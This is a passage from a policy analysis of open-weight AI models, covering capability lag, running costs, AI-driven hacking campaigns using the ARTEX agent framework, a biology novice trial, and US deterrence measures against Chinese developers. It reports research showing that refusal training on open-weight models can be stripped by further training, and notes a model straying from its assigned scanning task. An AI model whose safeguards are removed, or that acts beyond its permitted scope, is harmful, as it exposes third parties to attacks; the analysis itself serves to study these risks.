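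| Open models follow faster | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Open models follow faster and defenders are slow | 4 | 0 | 1 | 6 | −3 |

The two-month difference between a four-month and a six-month lag is the entire margin here.

Mythos Preview took no time to detect because Anthropic announced it, but a military laboratory would not announce its models. A government can decide quickly when dealing with a company under its own laws, as when Washington ordered the suspension of Fable three days after its launch. Negotiations between rival states would presumably take far longer.

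Deployment is usually the slowest part. Firefox is close to the best case, because it updates itself and its developers had early access to the new models. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that a first check with an early version of Mythos Preview led to fixes for 271 vulnerabilities in a single release. In April 2026 Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

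Few organisations can do this. For the 18 Firefox fixes Anthropic studied, the median time between publishing the code and releasing the update was 19 days. Companies commonly take many weeks or months to repair the software they run. AISI calls the lag a "preparation time", but only for defenders with access to the best closed models. Organisations outside Project Glasswing had to wait for others to find and fix the flaws in their software before they could install the updates.

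Publishing a fix also lets attackers work out the flaw and try to exploit it before users install the update. This used to take weeks. In 2017 the WannaCry worm appeared 59 days after Microsoft released the update that would have stopped it, and the security firm Mandiant found in a 2020 analysis that 16 of 25 vulnerabilities took a month or more to exploit. If anyone can now build an exploit for about $1,000 before the update ships, a defender who fixes hundreds of flaws in a month is also helping attackers find them. The fixes are still worth making, but they can raise the risk until users install them.

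### Why a steady lag can hide a growing gap

A lag measured in months says nothing about how much better the frontier model is. Suppose that the length of task a model can complete, counted in the time a human expert would need, doubles every D months. A frontier model that is L months ahead can then handle tasks longer by a factor of

2^(L/D).

If open models trail the frontier by four months, frontier models can handle tasks twice as long as open models can when task length doubles every four months, and about 1.5 times as long when it doubles every seven.

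| Lag | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 6 months | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 8 months | 4.0 | 2.2 |

Even when this factor stays the same, the difference in hours keeps growing. If open models can do 8-hour tasks today and frontier models can do 16-hour ones, then after a year of doubling every four months they can do 64-hour and 128-hour tasks, respectively. The lag is still four months, but the difference has grown from one working day to eight.

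Progress in hacking also seems to have sped up. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. By the spring of 2026, according to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, the British government thought that capabilities were doubling every four months. At the midpoint of AISI's estimate for 2025, open models lagged by eight months, or one doubling, so the frontier led by a factor of 2. At the midpoint for 2026, the lag was five and a half months, but with capabilities doubling every four months, the frontier led by a factor of 2.6. Open models therefore fell further behind in ability even as the lag shrank. The calculation is rough, since "capabilities" may not mean exactly task length, but it shows why a shrinking lag is weak evidence that the frontier is losing its advantage.

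The ExploitBench results fit this. Between CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 and the joint test of Kimi K3, the best open score rose by about ten points, to 32 per cent. The best closed score in CAISI's assessment was 57 per cent, and the leading American models averaged 76 per cent in the joint test. Differences in how the institutes ran the tests may explain some of the change.

In deterrence, the factor by which the frontier leads open models matters to governments that fear a rival's dominance. By that measure, the spread of open models has not made the leaders less threatening. Hospitals and power companies should look instead at the absolute capability of public models, which is improving about as fast as the frontier did half a year earlier.

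### Shorter preparation for new projects

Public weights also shorten the warning a state gets when it watches for dangerous AI projects. The state counts on the time a newcomer needs to become a threat, but a newcomer that starts from public weights can skip the first and most expensive stage of training.

GLM-5.3 gives an idea of how much a model can improve after its initial training. Z.ai says it used the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Post-training is the later stage, in which a developer teaches the trained model particular skills. The weights of GLM-5.2 became public in mid-June, and the much stronger GLM-5.3 appeared two months later. Z.ai's claim needs checking, though, because two versions of one base model should normally be the same size. SecureWorld reports 744 billion parameters (the individual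 numbers in the weights) for GLM-5.2, while *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports 320 billion for GLM-5.3.

If the claim is true, another group could in principle have made the same improvement in about the same time. It would have needed Z.ai's methods, its practice tasks and a lot of computing power. Most groups have none of these, but a state or a large company might have them.

Suppose, as an illustration, that a new project needs six months to collect chips and staff, four to train a base model and two for post-training. Its rivals have a year to notice it. If the project starts from public weights, it skips the four months of base training, and because it needs fewer chips, it might collect its chips and staff in two months instead of six. It would then be ready in four months, leaving its rivals a third of the time to notice it. It would also be harder to see for most of that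 time, because it never carries out the large training run that foreign analysts would look for.

Small groups working on ordinary computers wait longer for stronger models. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year of their release. A foreign intelligence service has almost no chance of spotting a project that small, and the only dependable warning is the time since the release of the frontier model the group is about to match.

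## What a public model lets weaker actors do

Downloading a model's weights is the easiest part of misusing it. The person must also run the model, either on their own hardware or through a company willing to run it for them, and turn its output into harm. In 2026 hackers did all of this with models well behind the frontier. In biology, the best experiment so far found that few beginners could complete the laboratory work even with AI, but public models have since overtaken the ones used in that experiment.

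### How long safeguards last

Before publishing a model, most developers train it to refuse dangerous requests. A team led by the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI, an AI security research non-profit, tested how well this training survives attempts to undo it. It built TamperBench, a standard set of simulated attacks, and ran it on 21 popular open-weight models. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports that the researchers could modify all 21 to bypass their protections.

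Those models had at most 8 billion parameters, so the study does not show how much work it would take to do the same to Kimi K3, which has about 350 times as many. But Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, and that developers can at most make this laborious.

Developers could instead leave dangerous material out of the training data, since it is hard to remove knowledge that a model has already learned. Casper and colleagues review mixed evidence on whether this works. Some studies found that filtering the data greatly reduced what models knew about biological risks, but another found that it did not work on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. Filtering seems to last best when it covers a whole field of science, and to work less well on narrow topics. One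 method used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training, but it also removed many harmless documents.

Nobody knows whether filtering hacking material out of training data can work, because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. Several Chinese developers nevertheless reduced the hacking abilities of their autumn 2026 releases. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, told the Bloomberg reporters Ding and Anderson that removing such material is worth the effort but "not perfect".

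### What it costs to run a model

A model's weights have to fit in the memory of the machines that run it. The space they need, in bytes, is roughly

M = N × b / 8,

where N is the number of parameters and b is the number of bits that each one takes up. Kimi K3 has 2.78 trillion parameters, mostly at 4 bits each, which comes to about 1.4 terabytes. The real figure is 1.56 terabytes, because some parts use more bits. K3 uses only about 103 billion parameters for any one token (a word or part of a word), but AMD (2026) explains that different tokens call on different parts of the model, so all the parts must stay in memory.

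The AI chipmaker AMD ran K3 on eight of its accelerators, each with about 300 gigabytes of memory. It checked the model's answers on a mathematics test but did not publish how fast the model ran. *Kimi K3 Self-Hosting vs API in 2026* (Maren, 2026) reports that the official instructions also start at eight accelerators. Moonshot recommends 64 or more for companies that want to run the model efficiently as a service, so a single group could manage with far fewer.

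Kimi K2.7-Code, an earlier Moonshot model for programming, has one trillion parameters. ModemGuides (2026) reports that the smallest published version of K2.6, which has the same design, takes up 340 gigabytes. That is about 2.7 bits per parameter, and such heavy compression usually makes a model somewhat worse. Moonshot published K2.7-Code's weights on 12 June, so if this is the K2.7 that Anthropic tested, its weights were public throughout Fable's suspension.

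Thunder Compute, which rents out chips, advertises machines for running K2.7 from $1.09 an hour. This is probably the price of one chip. A typical A100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so even the compressed model would need five.

The table compares the cost of the two models using figures from a hacking campaign in October 2026. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that the campaign lasted 11 days and that, in one break-in, the AI agents planning the attack read about 1.4 billion tokens.

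| | Kimi K3 | Kimi K2.7-Code |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for the weights | 1.56 TB | About 340 GB, heavily compressed |
| Fewest chips | 8 | 5 |
| Rent for 11 days | About $8,400 | About $1,400 |
| Hosted price per million tokens read | $3 | $0.95 |
| Hosted price per million tokens written | $15 | $4 |
| Hosted cost of reading 1.4 billion tokens | $4,200 | $1,330 |

*The rent assumes $4 an hour per chip for K3, an invented figure, and $1.09 for K2.7-Code. The hosted costs ignore the discounts that many providers give for repeated text.*

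A small criminal group could afford either model for one break-in. But the campaign had more than 200 targets, and if each had required as much reading, K3 would have cost at least $840,000 in total. Most targets probably needed much less. Even so, price matters a great deal to anyone attacking on this scale. Speed does too, because eight chips can serve only a limited number of agents at once.

This may be why hackers have not adopted K3, the strongest public model. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* reports that TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, had not recorded any incident involving K3 and believes it costs hackers too much to run. TeamT5 found that Chinese hackers prefer DeepSeek's models, which are cheap and have weak safeguards against hacking. The benchmark score of the best open-weight model can therefore overstate the capability of the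 models most attackers use.

Attackers also don't have to run a model themselves. They can look for a hosting company that does little to vet its customers, and some avoid paying by stealing the keys that customers use to access hosted models. Amazon's decoy systems recorded such thefts in October and early November, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*. The thieves used the stolen keys to run AI agents that hunted for more keys.

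### Hacking with a DeepSeek model

The October campaign used ARTEX, a program that a Chinese security engineer published on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026. He said it was for penetration testing, in which a client pays someone to attack its systems to find weaknesses. ARTEX has no AI model of its own, so the user connects one, which can be a hosted model such as Claude or GPT or an open-weight model. The user then types in a goal, and a planner divides the work among several AI agents that can run commands.

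The security company CrowdStrike attributes the campaign to Vapor Panda, an espionage group linked to China. From 17 October, a single ARTEX controller attacked more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries, telecoms companies and American semiconductor firms, in at least 14 countries. It ran mostly on a DeepSeek model but also used a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify.

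It is less clear how many of the attacks succeeded. CrowdStrike confirmed that the intruders were active inside nine organisations, where they installed a backdoor. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) reports that the company also told the news site CyberScoop that about 140 targets had been compromised. That number includes cases where CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence that the attackers had got in. The number of successful break-ins is also uncertain for the best-known ARTEX attack, on customers of ConnectWise's cloud backup service. Some accounts say that the attackers gained access to more than 2,250 customer systems, but Microsoft said only that they tried to. The security firm Huntress identified at least 162 that they had broken into, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*.

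Published weights would be just as hard to withdraw as ARTEX. ARTEX's developer took the program off GitHub on 8 October because of the attacks, nine days before Vapor Panda started using it. By then other users had made more than 12,000 copies, according to Freedom Bunker's *Chinese-Built AI Hacking Machine Lets Any Idiot Infiltrate Systems* (2026), and a commercial version was also circulating.

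The campaign shows that an open-weight model is good enough for large-scale espionage, but the attackers may have used DeepSeek's hosted service, which does not require the weights to be public. A Chinese-speaking attacker who stole data on about 67,000 people from South Korean banks combined ARTEX with Claude Code, a programming tool that runs on Anthropic's closed models. Publishing the weights matters when a provider would otherwise have refused the attacker or closed the account, and DeepSeek's weak safeguards suggest that its service might not have done either.

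American officials have also blamed Chinese models for more destructive attacks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Iran had used one in cyberattacks that shut down refrigeration in French supermarkets. He gave no evidence, and Chinese state media denied the claim.

### Experts and beginners

In an alert on 13 November, the FBI warned that ARTEX lets people with little technical skill carry out sophisticated attacks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*. It also said that some intruders had gained privileged access to a system within three hours of choosing their target. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state, carried out the three-hour attacks that Microsoft described. Those attacks are therefore weak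 evidence of what a beginner could do, although Freedom Bunker's headline combines the low-skill and three-hour claims.

Vapor Panda was also experienced. It has been attacking governments and companies since 2021, and its operator instructed the agents at important points. In an attack on a Greek government body, the operator supplied login keys from a 2022 copy of the mail server's directory and another key that apparently came from a 2024 leak. The victim had probably never changed the keys from 2022. The agents made good use of all these keys, but they relied on the operator to supply them.

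For a group like this, the main gain was speed. A CrowdStrike executive told CyberScoop that a person hacking by hand typically enters up to 40 commands an hour, but that the rate could exceed 1,500 with ARTEX. CrowdStrike also said that ARTEX probably lets one operator try more techniques on more targets at once than by hand, according to National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed*. TeamT5 says that Chinese state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they began using AI for routine tasks and writing malware. Some of that increase may have had other causes, such as new orders from their government.

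A lone hacker in the Chinese city of Zhuhai got much less from a DeepSeek model. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that he had set up an agent to choose targets, find published exploits and attack without further instructions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* reports that the agent's three attempts to break in by itself all failed, because the targets required a login or had switched off a vulnerable setting. The hacker, who already knew how to write exploits, did better by hand and stole data in one attack, but he did not take full control of any target.

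The best evidence that small criminal groups benefit from public models comes from South Korea. According to iAfrica, police arrested seven people suspected of attacking more than 90 organisations and stealing about 8.2 million records, mostly with ARTEX. It is unclear how skilled they were or which model they used. Google's researchers have also seen extortion gangs using ARTEX since late August, but have found no evidence of hacking without any human involvement.

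Expertise matters much less when a model's output is itself the harm, because the user doesn't have to break into a computer or work in a laboratory. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

### A trial with beginners in a laboratory

In biology, the fear is that a model could replace the experts a terrorist group lacks. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested part of this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups used a harmless virus to attempt five tasks that resemble the process of making a virus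 from its genetic sequence.

The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, without protocols or technical help, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed their samples did not know who had used AI.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference too small to be meaningful. More of the AI users succeeded at growing cells (69 per cent against 55 per cent), but that difference could also be due to chance.

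When the researchers pooled the results from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have more than doubled the success rate or reduced it by about a quarter. AI users also got further with tasks they did not finish. The researchers tracked 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a higher share of AI users than of other participants reached the step.

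Transcripts of the conversations suggest why AI did not help more. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for the DNA work they often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. A beginner may not recognise such mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because many laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

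The trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect. The researchers had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Because so few people completed them, the study had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion.

The trial used closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. In that respect they were closer to a modified open-weight model than to what an ordinary customer gets. The newest included GPT-5, which CAISI considers about as capable as DeepSeek V4 Pro. GLM-5.2 is better than both, so a group starting today could download a stronger model than most of those the participants used. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

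A real attack would be harder than the trial in some ways and easier in others. The researchers provided the laboratory and materials, which a terrorist would have to obtain without attracting attention. They also treated the tasks separately and simplified some of them. But the volunteers worked four hours a day for eight weeks and could not ask anyone for advice, while a determined group could spend years on the work or recruit a biologist. The trial is good evidence that a chatbot did not turn beginners into virologists in 2025. It is much weaker evidence about what a trained biologist could do with a 2026 model, because a biologist would be better at spotting the model's mistakes.

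### What defenders get out of it

In November 2026 the Israeli company A Security tested seven models on their ability to exploit flaws in web applications. It built the applications for the test and planted 14 flaws in each, so no model could have seen the answers during training. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 per cent of the flaws in every run, while GLM-5.3 and Google's closed Gemini 3.8 Flash each found 86 per cent per run. The ranking means little because that gap is only one flaw in 14.

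The difference in cost is much larger. DeepSeek's model cost $0.81 for each flaw it found and proved, while the closed models cost between $9.54 and $31.85. GLM-5.3 cost $10.49, more than the cheapest closed model. These figures leave out several parts of a full scan, and the test did not include any of Anthropic's models.

Low prices should help defenders most with the systems they tend to neglect. The FBI says ARTEX is particularly good at breaking into supplier portals, old services and staff tools that receive less attention than a company's main products. Few organisations would pay a specialist to examine all of these systems regularly, but many could afford to scan them at about a dollar per flaw. Attackers pay the same low prices and don't have to repair what they find. They also care less about accuracy. DeepSeek's model strayed from its assigned task more often than the other models,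 which could lead a defender to damage systems it had no permission to test.

Defenders sometimes get to use a model before attackers do. Z.ai warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published GLM-5.3's weights in August, according to Ding and Anderson. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 to investigate the July 2026 break-in is still the clearest case of a defender benefiting from a public model in a real attack.

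### Who gains most, and whom punishment reaches

*Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* predicted in 2025 that open weights would help beginners attempt attacks they couldn't manage alone and help criminals and states do more of what they already did. So far the evidence is stronger for the prediction about criminals and states. Experienced hackers know which targets are worth attacking, often already have stolen passwords or keys, and can step in when an AI agent gets stuck.

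In Commey's model, by contrast, opportunists gain most from a release. This is consistent with experienced groups having gained a lot from AI, because his model measures only what a release adds to the tools people would have had anyway. Experienced groups also use Claude and ChatGPT, and would probably keep finding ways to do so if nobody published weights. A public model makes their work cheaper and harder to interrupt. Someone who would give up after a closed model's first refusal may attack only if a public model is available.

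Open weights did not make the attacks untraceable in these cases. CrowdStrike linked the October campaign to Vapor Panda through the group's infrastructure and recovered transcripts in which the operator gave the agents orders in Chinese. An AI agent that keeps a record of its work can leave investigators more evidence than a person typing commands would.

Attacking more targets also makes an attacker easier to catch. Suppose that an attacker gains *g* from each of *n* targets, that each attack carries an independent chance *d* of exposing them, and that a share *r* of exposed attackers receive a penalty F. Punishment deters only if

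F > n × g / (r × (1 − (1 − d)ⁿ)).

If *d* is 1 per cent and *r* is 1, figures chosen only for illustration, the penalty has to exceed about 105 times *g* with 10 targets and about 231 times *g* with 200. The penalty needed to deter the attacker only slightly more than doubles for 20 times as many targets, because an attacker with 200 targets is very likely to be caught.

Deterrence is weakest at *r*, the chance that an exposed attacker is punished. If only one exposed attacker in 20 is punished, the penalty must be 20 times as large as if punishment were certain. Police in South Korea could reach the suspects there. CrowdStrike believes that the attacker who stole from the banks was probably an individual in China, so South Korea would need Beijing's help to arrest him. Vapor Panda's campaign was still under way when CrowdStrike exposed it. Other governments could threaten China with sanctions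 or retaliation, but states have long spied on one another despite such threats, and few would risk a serious conflict over espionage alone. Such threats should be more likely to deter an attack that would cut off electricity or kill people.

Threats of punishment would do least to stop a terrorist group that wanted to make a biological weapon. Its main obstacles are doing the laboratory work and getting equipment and materials unnoticed. Nobody appears to have published a trial like Hong and colleagues' with 2026 models, so it is unknown how much current public models make the laboratory work easier.

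## Whether threats from abroad can stop a release

A foreign government can threaten a developer that is about to publish a model, even though it may not be able to threaten the people most likely to misuse it. The developer could lose chips, investors and customers, and its own government has trade to protect. In the second half of 2026, the United States put heavy pressure on Chinese developers, but it does not appear to have threatened any of them with a specific penalty for publishing a specific model. The evidence is therefore mostly about whether pressure slows developers down, and there is little about whether threats deter them from publishing.

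### The logic of deterring a release

Punishing a developer after it has published a model does not recover a single copy. The only remaining purpose is to discourage the next release. This makes the threat hard to believe, because the government has to pay for the punishment when the harm is already done. Let K be the cost of punishing, V the value of preventing the next dangerous release, and d the amount by which the punishment lowers the chance of that release. Punishing is worthwhile only if

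d × V > K.

If K is 15 and V is 200 (invented values), the punishment has to lower the chance of a release by more than 7.5 percentage points. But if a competitor would publish an equivalent model a few weeks later, preventing the release might be worth only 20, and the chance would have to fall by more than 75 points. A threat against Moonshot alone is therefore weak as long as Z.ai and DeepSeek can publish something similar.

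The developer makes a different calculation. Let G be its gain from publishing and F the loss from the penalty. Let p be the chance that it suffers the penalty if it publishes, and q the chance that it suffers the same penalty even if it holds back. The threat works if

(p − q) × F > G.

Suppose F is 100 and G is 20. A penalty that follows half of all releases and never falls on a developer that holds back has a deterrent value of 50, which is more than G. A penalty that follows 90 per cent of releases but also falls on 80 per cent of developers that hold back has a deterrent value of only 10. Governments that want to look tough can easily make the mistake of punishing developers that hold back, because promising to leave a rival alone is harder than threatening it.

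Foreign governments may have very little time to make a threat. Kimi K3's weights total 1.56 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could send in about 21 minutes. The threat therefore has to be in place before anyone knows about the release. Moonshot and Z.ai have given one to two weeks' notice, but developers give notice for their own reasons and would probably stop giving it if foreign governments used the time to interfere.

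Whether a threat works also depends on who decides to release the model. The Chinese government could restrain all its developers at once, which makes it the most useful target, but it has wanted open releases. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which investigated Chinese models with the House Select Committee on China, China's State Council has ordered the building of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". An employee could also copy the weights and post them without permission. A foreign threat might make the company guard its weights better, but it won't deter that employee, and a company that published deliberately could blame a leak.

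### Denying chips

Cutting off computing power hurts a developer more than any other US measure short of force. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for certain overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing to companies headquartered in China. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that some operators already renting to these companies must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. The department will decide on licence applications case by case.

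Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents its computing power and prefers overseas providers. A person familiar with its operations told Reuters that losing all its overseas computing could extend the time between major releases from the usual six months to 12 or more, and that Kimi K4 might not appear until mid-2027. The Reuters report, carried by The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, adds that Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November. The new rule could delay that release until the first quarter of 2027 or later. The model was already late, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation.

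These estimates come from unnamed insiders, and the effect will vary between companies. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas data centres than other Chinese developers do. Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use its chips. Four days after the rule took effect, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it had built on an existing model. Moonshot is looking for computing power in Europe.

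The rule is credible because it is already in force, but it doesn't deter publication. A Chinese company that kept all its models private would lose the same chips, so p and q are equal. The rule works by denying companies chips, which delays both open and closed models.

The department could in theory change this by using its case-by-case licences to allow access to computing only if the developer has its models tested before publishing them. It has given no public sign that it plans to. Another obstacle is that the licence would go to the data centre's operator, which doesn't control what its customer does with the weights.

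Denying chips also harms the United States. Its companies lose sales, and some friendly countries lose easy access to chips. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* reports that shipments of high-end AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need a licence, unless they are for American companies or their subsidiaries. The restrictions also give China more reason to make its own chips, and the threat will weaken as those chips improve. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy because it was trying to make its own, though he thought it was probably many years behind.

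### Sanctions

Sanctions can cut a company off from American suppliers, customers or banks. The mildest version is the Entity List, a Commerce Department blacklist. Companies on it need a licence to buy goods that fall under American export rules, and the department normally refuses.

Z.ai was already on the list when it published what the US government called the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far. The listing may have slowed the company, but it did not stop the release. It also weakened later threats, because a developer that has already been penalized cannot avoid that penalty by withholding a model. The United States could threaten Z.ai with a harsher penalty or offer to remove it from the list, and the offer might be more persuasive.

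China can retaliate. In June 2026, after Washington expanded a list of companies it links to the Chinese military, Beijing barred exports of dual-use goods (civilian goods that also have military uses) to ten American companies. The ten include two rare-earth producers, MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, according to Global Times' *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026). Sanctions on a popular developer could also hurt the American companies that build on its models.

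Diplomacy makes the threat of harsh sanctions less believable. The United States and China have a trade truce that runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, and their leaders expect to meet again in December. A Chinese developer could reasonably guess that Washington would not risk the truce and the meeting over one model. Still, the truce has not stopped every measure. After the November rule took effect, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed, a company it suspects of diverting AI chips to China, on the Entity List.

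### Why a ban at home does not disarm attackers abroad

A government can easily ban a foreign model within its own borders, and the threat is believable because the government controls its own courts and agencies. But the ban restrains only people who are under its jurisdiction and willing to obey it. If Congress banned Kimi K3, a hospital in Ohio would have to delete its copy and American cloud companies would stop offering the model. A hacker in another country could keep using the file he had already downloaded, or get it from a host outside the United States. A hacker in Ohio would already be breaking more serious laws, so the ban probably wouldn't stop him either.

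The House committees describe the breaches at South Korean banks as an early warning for the United States, because the attacker used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. But he was probably in China, so no American or South Korean ban on using DeepSeek would have applied to him.

A ban addresses other dangers. The committees compare Chinese models to Huawei and ZTE equipment. Small American phone companies bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later paid $5 billion to replace it. A company that never adopts a Chinese model avoids the risk of hidden instructions in it and the cost of removing it later. These are reasonable grounds for keeping such models out of sensitive systems, but they have little to do with what attackers can download.

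The threat of a ban can also change what users do. Cursor told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. If many customers leave, Chinese developers will lose some income, since their newer licences require certain large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. But a ban on all Chinese models would also cover those whose weights are private, so it gives developers no particular reason to withhold weights. It could also hurt defenders such as Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 to investigate its break-in in July.

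### Liability and sabotage

Liability would make a developer pay for harm that others do with its model. It could be a strong incentive for Meta or OpenAI, whose offices and money are within reach of American courts. A foreign victim of a Chinese model would have to find a court with jurisdiction and assets to seize. The victim would also have to show that the developer was responsible, which may be hard. An ARTEX attack, for example, may involve a tool made by one person, a model made by a company, and a user who ignores the rules of both.

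Licence terms do little to prevent misuse. *Beyond the Binary* cites allegations that Chinese researchers used Meta's models for military purposes even though the licence forbade it. If only one country imposed strict liability, it might mainly discourage its own developers from publishing, while foreign developers carried on.

Sabotage before release is the closest equivalent to MAIM, but it is much harder once the model is finished. K3's weights would fit on a portable drive, and the developer would need only one surviving copy to release them. An attacker would have a better chance during training, but may not know then whether the developer will publish the model.

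A foreign government may find it easier to learn about a planned release than to stop it. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a single undisclosed flaw in Slack or the iPhone is enough to spy on AI projects at most companies. A spy who read the right messages could learn the release date. The spy's government would then have days to decide whether to attack a company in a nuclear-armed country to stop the release. Few developers would take a threat of attack seriously unless the model were exceptionally dangerous.

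The prospect of an attack could also lead a developer to publish its weights early, since thousands of downloaded copies would protect against their loss. Secretly corrupting the weights would avoid prompting an early release, but American companies also use Chinese open models, so the damage from an American attack could spread to the US economy.

### What Washington did from July to December

*White House* (Stan, 2026) reported on 23 July that a White House official had accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips and distilling American models to build Kimi K3, and that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. The official, science adviser Michael Kratsios, said the chips were Blackwells, Nvidia's most advanced. It is unclear how many Moonshot allegedly had. Bloomberg had reported that Moonshot used about 20,000 Nvidia chips through an agreement with Alibaba. Moonshot said K3's gains came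 from changes to its architecture, not from distillation.

The accusation came a few days before Moonshot was due to publish the weights, when a threat could still have stopped the release. Moonshot published them anyway, but this is poor evidence that threats fail. Kratsios complained about how Moonshot had built the model, and there is no report that anyone asked the company to withhold it.

Officials were considering stronger measures. The New York Times reported that the White House preferred bans on particular Chinese models to a blanket ban, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. It also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying for restrictions, although OpenAI had signed the industry letter against them. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reported that the administration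 had weighed sanctions against Chinese laboratories accused of distillation. Bessent, whose department runs most American financial sanctions, shared the concern that Chinese developers were breaking American rules. The Treasury does not appear to have sanctioned Moonshot by early December.

The administration then changed course. At a closed meeting on 4 August, officials told American companies that Chinese open-weight models would be exempt from the voluntary programme President Trump had ordered in June, through which AI companies could submit their most advanced models for government review. *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, attributes this account to people familiar with the decision. The government had not published the framework.

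Washington probably lost little information through the exemption. Chinese developers had no strong reason to volunteer for testing, and American and British testers were able to examine Kimi K3 before its weights became public. But the exemption sent a confusing signal about which releases Washington would punish. Within two weeks, Chinese developers heard first that they might face bans or sanctions, and then that the government would not include their open models in its main testing programme.

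The pressure grew again in the autumn. On 8 September the National Security Agency and two other agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models. They said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. China called the charge "groundless". That month Congress advanced a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). An order that became public in October barred DeepSeek's models from federal civilian agencies' systems.

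On 20 November the Republican chairmen of the two House committees published their report. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, their 12 recommendations would ban all Chinese models from federal systems and federal contract work, and remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The chairmen also want a national programme to build American open-weight models. The committees can't impose any of this by themselves.

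| Date in 2026 | Measure | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|
| July | Accusations against Moonshot over chips and distillation | No sign of sanctions |
| July | Bans on selected Chinese models | No general ban on using any model |
| 4 August | Exemption of Chinese open-weight models from voluntary testing | Decided, according to unnamed sources |
| October | Bar on DeepSeek in federal civilian systems | In force |
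| 19 November | Licences for overseas computing | In force, with time for existing services to apply |
| 20 November | House committees' recommendations | Proposals only |

The measures that took effect restricted chips or federal use, regardless of whether a developer published its weights. The chip restrictions may still make dangerous public models rarer by leaving Chinese developers with less computing power to train them. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that limits on remote computing would have a major effect on the large training runs behind flagship models, while measures against distillation would affect smaller updates sooner.

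### A ban on releasing expert virologists

If threats by one government are unlikely to stop a release, several governments could instead agree on which models nobody should publish. Hendrycks and colleagues propose an international ban on releasing the weights of models with the skills of an expert virologist.

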